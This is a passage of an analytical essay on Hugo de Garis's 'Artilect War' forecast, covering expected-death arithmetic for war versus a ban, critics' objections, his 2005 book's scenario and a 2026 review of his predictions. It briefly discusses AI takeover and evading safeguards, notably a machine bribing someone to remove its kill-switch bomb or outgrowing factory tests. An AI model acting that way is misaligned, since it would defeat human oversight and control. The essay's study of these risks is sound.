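The case for war gets weaker still if the war might fail. Say it prevents artilects with probability *q*, and that otherwise the artilects arrive anyway and threaten the 5 billion survivors. The expected deaths from war are then 5 + 5(1 − *q*)*p* billion, and the condition becomes

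*p* > 1/(1 + *q*).

With an even chance of success, the Terran would need to put the risk of extermination above two thirds.

Future generations change the answer far more. Suppose another 990 billion people will be born if humanity survives, and that the survivors of a war would still have these descendants. Extermination would then mean the loss of 1,000 billion lives, while the war would still kill 5 billion, so a war that is sure to succeed is preferable if the risk of extermination is above 0.5 per cent. If the war has only a 50 per cent chance of success, the threshold is about 1 per cent. De Garis's Terrans seem to reason like this, since they fight to preserve the species and not only themselves. But a war on this scale could itself end humanity, and if the chance of that is 5 per cent, the threshold for a war that otherwise succeeds rises to about 5.5 per cent.

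So far the only alternative to war has been to let the Cosmists build. Suppose instead that governments can agree on a ban and verify it, and that it works nine times out of ten. A Terran who counts only present lives expects at most 1 billion deaths under the ban, even if artilects are certain to kill everyone, and should always prefer it to the war. A Terran who also counts future generations needs a more reliable ban. If artilects carry a 10 per cent risk of extermination, the ban must work more than 95 per cent of the time to be better than a war that is certain to prevent them from being built.

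But a war seems unlikely to be that reliable. Five billion survivors would include people who knew how to build computers, so the winners would still need a ban and inspectors to enforce it. If inspectors could verify a ban, Terrans would have a strong reason to try one before fighting, and if they couldn't, winning the war would not keep Terrans safe for long.

A ban would not satisfy the Cosmists, however, and de Garis's own values show how difficult a compromise could be. He wrote that one true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and that it would be a greater tragedy for it never to be born than for humanity to go extinct. By that measure, a 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> chance of building an artilect would be worth 10 billion human lives. De Garis gives no reason in the essay for accepting this valuation. He also makes the Terrans the attackers and the Cosmists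 the defenders, although anyone who accepted his figure would have a stronger motive to start a war than any Terran.

### Moravec's more peaceful version

Moravec also expected machines to replace people, but without a war. Finney (1997) compared the two forecasts for the Extropians list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. In both, the machines develop in space while humans keep the Earth. Moravec thought this would be stable for a time because the machines would leave the Earth alone while their abilities matured. In de Garis's version, as Finney described it, the Terrans chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, and the Cosmists hurry to build weapons of their own. This ruled out the only peaceful solution de Garis had offered, since in 1990 he had suggested emigration as a possible way to avoid the conflict. Finney was not alarmed, noting that de Garis was still working on a million-neuron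 "milli-brain" and had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

Moravec and de Garis differed mostly about how people would react to being replaced. Moravec told Smith that robots were like children who eventually stop needing their parents, and that humans should "gracefully" bow out after living alongside them "in some style for a while at least". He said little about people who would refuse. De Garis was right to take them seriously, since many people are unlikely to accept being replaced as calmly as Moravec did. But they could refuse through votes, strikes or laws, and de Garis was quick to conclude that refusal would lead to killing.

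### Building what he warned against

The most common objection concerned de Garis's own conduct. E. Shaun Russell, who had once met him at a party, doubted that anybody who truly feared extermination would be trying to create superior AI. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: AI*, answered that nearly every microbiologist and genetic engineer also knows how others could misuse their work. That comparison understates the contradiction in de Garis's position, because microbiologists generally want a cure and fear the weapon, whereas he wanted the very thing that he said might kill everyone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly called him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" in his profile *Hugo de Garis*.

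De Garis largely agreed. "I feel I am part of the problem," he said, and he argued that pioneering the field gave him a strong moral obligation to start a public discussion. In the 2001 essay he described himself as "quite schizophrenic". He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain, but not as the "father of gigadeaths". He wrote that a true Cosmist would have kept quiet and carried on working.

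De Garis told the public what he was doing and why it might be dangerous, which answers the charge of dishonesty but does not explain why he carried on. He argued separately that for the next 30 years or so, brain-like computers would be too useful to suppress, because they would clean houses, teach children and create great wealth. He could also fairly say that his modules were nowhere near an artilect. But if the industry became as rich as he predicted, a ban would be far harder to impose in 30 years than in 2001. He had also openly welcomed international rivalry in 1997 because it would speed up Cosmism.

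De Garis would regret the absence of artilects more than the end of humanity. This gives him a reason to build them, and he can still think that everyone else deserves a warning, so his position is much less contradictory than it appears.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who shared many of the Extropians' hopes for technology, was more worried about the warnings themselves. In June 2000, he wrote that de Garis was exaggerating and, by setting up the conflict in advance "in a very cartoonish manner", was possibly worsening the problem he wanted to avoid (quoted in Atkins, 2000, *Re: Hugo de Garis*). Sandberg still gave him credit for thinking ahead. Moss (2000), in *Re: Hugo de Garis*, thought even that was too generous, because a vision of gigadeath did nothing to address the philosophical questions. The idea of treating a more capable mind like a nuclear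 weapon disturbed him, and he asked when another person's abilities become a legitimate reason to feel threatened.

Yudkowsky (2000), later one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, was harsher. He grouped de Garis with Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose article that April on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology had caused a stir. Yudkowsky saw "no visible sign" that either man cared about preventing the disasters he foresaw, and thought both had picked their scenarios for dramatic impact.

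The following January, Sandberg (2001) sharpened his complaint in *Re: DiscoveryCh - AI*, accusing de Garis of promoting "a simplistic YES!/NEVER! shouting match", which he called "in a way a self-fulfilling prophecy". The objection is serious because de Garis's war depends heavily on what each side expects. If Cosmists arm because they expect Terrans to kill them, then telling them to expect it makes the war more likely. The publicity also encouraged people to pick a side. Den Otter's post mentions online teams for Cosmists and Terrans, both apparently headed by de Garis. Den Otter wrote, "Guess I am a Terran then, though it sounds a bit Luddite."

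That was far from taking up arms, and de Garis's audience seems to have been amused more often than frightened. De Garis was also trying to widen the debate. Sandberg complained that AI researchers were discussing the consequences of AI without knowing much about economics, social systems or philosophy. A month later, de Garis wrote that he was trying to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton ethicist, to write a book on "Artilect Ethics". But his publicity still gave little attention to people like Warwick, who feared the machines and wanted to merge with them.

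### Familiar causes and human misuse

Goertzel admired de Garis's courage but found his political forecasts much less convincing than his science. He doubted there would be another world war, and suspected that any such war would be about "religion and money and national pride". He thought the quarrel over AI would be important, but that people would mix it up with all their other conflicts.

De Garis's own Russian example supports Goertzel. The Bolsheviks fought the civil war mainly against the White armies, not the Mensheviks, so the theorists' quarrel did not determine the two sides. His 1997 web page also described Japan, China and the United States competing to build brains. If that competition led to war, each side would be fighting for its own machines, and there might be no Terran army. De Garis could reply that extinction is a larger stake than money or pride, but that would matter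 only if enough people, including those who command armies, came to believe in the danger and let it outweigh their other loyalties.

In 1998 Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, both at the University of Edinburgh, questioned the danger itself in *Just Another Artifact*, citing de Garis's 1990 paper as a summary of such fears. They argued that people identify too closely with machines. Humans want power, so they assume that anything intelligent must want it too, although a chess computer can beat most people without any notion of power. Bryson and Kime thought that such false concerns distract from the real danger that the people who control AI will misuse it through carelessness or malice.

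One of their examples weakens their case. The internet worm of the 1980s disabled many computers because a programming mistake made it copy itself repeatedly on the same machine. They used it to show that a program can do harm without intending to, but if a machine can take over resources without ambition, its lack of ambition is little reassurance. De Garis's 1990 argument relied on scarcity and changing values, and did not require artilects to crave power.

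De Garis's war could also start even if artilects were harmless, as long as enough Terrans believed they were dangerous, and people would do all the killing. Bryson and Kime wanted people to gain practical experience of real AI systems so that they would judge them more accurately. That experience might calm the Terrans if their fear is mistaken, but it would do nothing to stop a war if the fear is justified.

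## The 2005 book and the record of the forecasts

De Garis finished a book-length draft of *The Artilect War* in 2001, and ETC Publications of California published the book in 2005. He had already written about the two camps, the runaway machine and the billions of deaths. In the draft he joined them into one story, with dates for the technologies, a trigger for the war and long speculation about what artilects would do afterwards.

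De Garis knew that many people would not take the story seriously. A literary agent had called an earlier version "fantastical". Peter Singer, whom de Garis was still urging to write about artilect ethics, told him he couldn't decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

### The machines

The scenario starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. De Garis extended the trend until one atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. In a 2008 conference paper, he derived his figure of 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second for the human brain from 100 billion neurons, with 10,000 connections each and ten bits a second per connection. He calculated that even a hand-held machine with one bit per atom would process about a trillion trillion times as much.

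Circuits this dense would explode from their own heat, so he proposed reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and in principle gives off no heat. Molecular robots would place the atoms, and an artificial version of embryo growth would let large machines assemble themselves. He also counted on quantum computers, which he thought could often perform 2<sup>N</sup> operations at once with N bits. That overstates their power, because a measurement returns only one result and the quantum speed-up applies only to certain problems.

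De Garis expected engineers to make these fast machines intelligent by copying the brain's circuits, once molecular robots had revealed how those circuits work. His timetable therefore depended mostly on neuroscience, which he thought would need many decades.

### The case for each camp

De Garis thought the best argument for Cosmism was the "big picture", in which one species on one small planet hardly matters. He illustrated it with an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can evolve into a many-celled creature, which means there will be no plants, people or Beethoven's Ninth. He argued that if that is a tragedy, so is a decision never to build artilects, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria".

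The story makes it plausible that new forms of life can be worth having. It gives much less reason to sacrifice human lives for them, because bacteria have no plans or attachments to lose, and they survived anyway. Also, if people don't matter from the cosmic viewpoint, artilects presumably don't either.

The Terrans' main concern is risk, which only a decision never to build artilects would reduce to zero. Readers of de Garis's website suggested safeguards, including a bomb inside every machine. He replied that this might work on an isolated machine, but that people could not destroy a network without doing enormous harm to themselves. A machine that knew about the bomb could also bribe someone to remove it, perhaps with a cure for cancer. Factory tests would not reassure the Terrans either, since a machine's intelligence might start growing rapidly during the test.

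These replies are convincing when applied to a machine that already outthinks its owners. But de Garis expected decades of weaker machines first, and engineers could use that time to test safeguards and learn from the failures.

### How the war begins

In the draft, de Garis explains how the quarrel would become a war, which he had not done in 1990. He begins with household robots that converse better every year, until their owners wonder how intelligent the manufacturers will let them get. Terran extremists sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs, but most people tolerate the machines until one does serious harm, perhaps by poisoning its owners or causing a stock-market shock that puts millions out of work. The United Nations then tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence.

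Some countries resist because their economies depend on the industry. Embargoes and further accidents eventually lead every government to side with the Terrans, and the authorities spy on researchers in their homes. The Cosmists form a secret society and move several hundred people to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. There they work on artilects and on weapons small enough to hide, such as plagues that destroy human brains. The Terrans discover the colony and threaten it, and the Cosmists threaten Earth in return.

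The colony explains how a group too small to field an army could kill billions. But the scenario requires cheap space travel, a secret kept for years, and a few hundred people who can hold off the rest of humanity. De Garis doubted that last part himself. When he considered whether the Cosmists could flee, he thought billions of Terrans would out-invent and catch them. He called the later stages speculation and said the details didn't matter much, since most routes led to gigadeath. But the details do matter, because police could arrest Cosmists who had neither a colony nor an armed state on their side.

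The votes he held after his lectures made him more pessimistic. He had expected about 10 per cent of each audience to favour building artilects, but the result was usually close to even. People who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity, and in his own scenario fear pushes the majority, and then every government, to the Terran side. An even split would suggest a civil war within each country, whereas a Terran world would be hunting a small minority.

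De Garis's 2008 version leaves out the asteroid. The Terrans seize the global government, which he by then thought likely by mid-century, and use it to start a major war by killing Cosmists, who have armed themselves and strike back. In 1990, by contrast, he had hoped that a world government might keep artilects from being built, and in the glossary of the 2001 draft he expected one to "banish major wars".

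The draft also lists eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe. In one, which de Garis thought "might just be the one that happens in reality", the Cosmists escape and build artilects, which then leave the solar system. He rejected it because the Terrans would hunt the Cosmists down first. In another, the Terrans quickly kill a few million Cosmists. The list does not include a ban that governments enforce without mass killing.

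### The Cyborgs

Several readers told de Garis that he had overlooked people who would rather join the machines, as Warwick planned to. In the draft he treated these "Cyborgs" mainly as a branch of the Cosmists, partly to keep the story simple. By 2008 he had given them arguments of their own. Danaylov (2012) called them "Cyborgists" in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, the introduction to an interview.

The Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by turning everyone into an artilect, so that no Terrans remain. De Garis thought this would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He expected many people to find the idea repellent and poorer countries to take longer to afford it. He also doubted that a Cyborg would remain human. By his estimate, matter the size of a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain, so a mother who added it to her baby's brain would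 in effect have "killed" her baby. Since nobody could see such an implant, Terrans would become more paranoid. In 2008 de Garis concluded that the spread of Cyborgs would hasten the Terrans' first strike.

The grain of sugar is an extreme case, however. De Garis conceded that the human and machine parts of an early Cyborg might contribute about equally, and that it would then make sense to distinguish Cyborgs from artilects. His Terrans would have to act in those early years, before anything could overpower them. The Cyborgs they faced would be relatives and colleagues with modest implants, who would be hard to hate as aliens and would have good reason to oppose a purge.

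Cyborgs would probably ease the conflict at first by giving people an option between building godlike machines and banning them. They would make it worse if some implants later became much more powerful than others, because the police could then enforce a limit on intelligence only by looking inside people's heads.

### His own side

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for expecting everyone else to choose. In the draft he sided with the Cosmists. He liked the idea of becoming an artilect but thought his old self would be lost in the new one, so he reasoned that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

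De Garis was less sure whether building artilects would justify the deaths. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he insisted that he was not the kind of Cosmist who would calmly sacrifice a billion people for one artilect. He asked himself whether he would carry on if he were certain his work would lead to billions of deaths. His "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but as a human being he found the idea repulsive, and he did not settle the question. The answer would have been easy if he had fully believed his February 2001 essay, which valued one artilect far above the whole of humanity. In 2008 he still described himself as highly ambivalent.

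### After the war, and the religious reading

De Garis speculated that if the Cosmists won, artilects with molecular parts might soon be able to build "femtolects" out of the particles inside atomic nuclei. Parts a million times smaller could signal a million times faster, and 10<sup>18</sup> times as many would fit in the same space, so a femtolect could process 10<sup>24</sup> times as much. Artilects might then fight a "scaling war" over whether to build femtolects, as humans might over whether to build artilects. This is awkward for the Cosmists, because an argument that justifies sacrificing humans for artilects also justifies sacrificing artilects for femtolects, and so on for as long as anything better is possible.

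De Garis called Cosmism a "scientist's religion". In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, counted de Garis's book among the supporting texts of a movement he called Apocalyptic AI, led by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He compared their books with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel trapped in weak, mortal bodies, history moves inevitably towards a great change, and people then live for ever in a perfected world. In the AI books, they do so as minds copied into computers. Geraci cited de Garis on the need for a new religion and on the suggestion that the rise of the artilect may be inherent in the laws of physics.

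The awe and the inevitability fit de Garis well, but the salvation does not. Moravec and Kurzweil offered people immortality, while de Garis expected a war and possibly extinction, with eternal life mainly for the machines. A religious pattern also does not show that a forecast is false. Geraci thought such ideas shape public debate and funding whether or not they are accurate. He also described how Shinto and Buddhist beliefs help the Japanese welcome robots. If culture matters that much, de Garis may have been wrong to expect the same split everywhere.

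The writer Giulio Prisco, who embraced Cosmism as a religion, was confident that Cosmists would not start a war. He argued that education and civilisation were making people gentler, even towards animals. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, replied that the meat industry was larger than ever before, and that people in rich countries had handed the killing to slaughterhouse workers rather than given it up. Abbott also complained that Prisco mentioned violence against scientists but not the harm that states and companies do with technology, an omission that made the attackers look merely irrational.

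Abbott's example is a good answer to Prisco's faith in progress, but it doesn't establish who would start the war. In de Garis's account, the Terrans usually threaten or strike first, out of fear, so Prisco's argument requires both the Terrans and the Cosmists to be peaceful. Prisco imagined the Cosmists leaving for the stars and keeping an embassy on Earth for anyone who wanted to follow, but de Garis's Terrans would never let them leave.

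### The technology in December 2026

Most of the dates de Garis gave for hardware have passed or are close. Researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but memory chips on sale in 2026 still use far more atoms per bit. Nobody has built the molecular robots he expected between 2020 and 2030. He also thought a brain-building industry would be worth more than a trillion dollars a year by 2020, but no such industry existed by then.

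His date for human-level machine intelligence was wrong in the other direction. In 2001 he doubted that it would arrive within 50 years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

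De Garis's 1990 forecast that a ban would become a pressing question between about 2009 and 2039 has held up better. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs, and in 2025 it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. The 30-year window is wide, but he chose it before building any brain-like hardware, and his later experience seems to have made his forecasts worse.

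De Garis's dates were far too late mainly because he tied his timetable to neuroscience, and AI advanced by a different route. A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, while backpropagation adjusts its weights. Further training rewards useful answers. The model runs on mass-produced chips, and its makers did not have to decipher the brain, evolve circuits or place atoms one by one.

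De Garis was right that neural networks would win out over hand-written rules, and that engineers would build systems they could not fully explain. He also foresaw talking machines that would start as amusing toys and, a few years later, talk well enough to make people uneasy. He expected them to be inside household robots, but chatbots came first.

### Has there been time for a war?

De Garis called the period between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the explosive growth of that intelligence the "climbing time". He thought that if it lasted less than about five years, people would not have time to form camps, so the war he predicted between them would not happen, and any war would be between humans and artilects. He expected the climbing time to last at least ten years and to begin no earlier than 2030.

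If the climb began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and AI researchers become replaceable in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the climb to that point takes about five years. That is right at de Garis's limit if explosive growth follows immediately. An earlier starting point would lengthen the climbing time, as would a delay between automated research and an explosion. If the short forecasts are right, a war between Cosmists and Terrans is less likely, but the artilect will arrive sooner. By de Garis's reasoning that is bad news, since he gave humans no chance in a war against artilects.

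### The politics in December 2026

De Garis expected species dominance to become the main issue in world politics. In 2012 Danaylov reported that de Garis believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014, helped by two Hollywood films. Steven Spielberg shelved one of them, *Robopocalypse*, in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did bring the danger to many readers in 2014, but most politicians paid little attention until after the release of ChatGPT.

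The public is now uneasy about AI, as de Garis predicted. An October 2026 report on American opinion by the polling centre AP-NORC is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But people can think so without ranking AI above the cost of living or war, and they may be worried about jobs or false information rather than which species is dominant. AI is an important political issue in 2026, but not the dominant one. De Garis mostly expected it to become dominant around the middle of the century or later, so this forecast is still open.

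One of de Garis's political forecasts has proved very accurate. In 2001 he expected a growing rivalry between the United States and China, in which neither could risk letting the other get ahead in military AI. Since 2022 the American government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses.

Organised groups now campaign for and against faster AI development, but they do not match his camps. The 2025 call for a prohibition would allow superintelligence once scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it, which a Terran would never accept. Many people building more powerful AI say they want it to serve humanity, which is not a Cosmist aim. A few people do welcome succession, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2023 that humans should prepare for AI to succeed them. But no major party has formed around that view,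 and the Cyborgs hardly exist as a political group, since brain implants mostly treat illness and disability.

De Garis doubted in 1990 that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist in time, and so far he has been right. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments had not yet agreed to create such a framework, and it would still be much weaker than a world government.

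But enforcement might be easier than de Garis feared. He worried about people building artilects in their basements, but training a leading model in 2026 takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and such data centres are difficult to hide. A few hundred Cosmists on an asteroid would struggle to run a data centre of that size. This advantage could disappear if training becomes much cheaper.

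De Garis's forecast of war cannot be checked yet, because he placed the war in the second half of the century. In his 2001 scenario, the stages leading up to it include a UN ban, embargoes against countries that refuse the ban, and Terran governments everywhere, none of which has happened.
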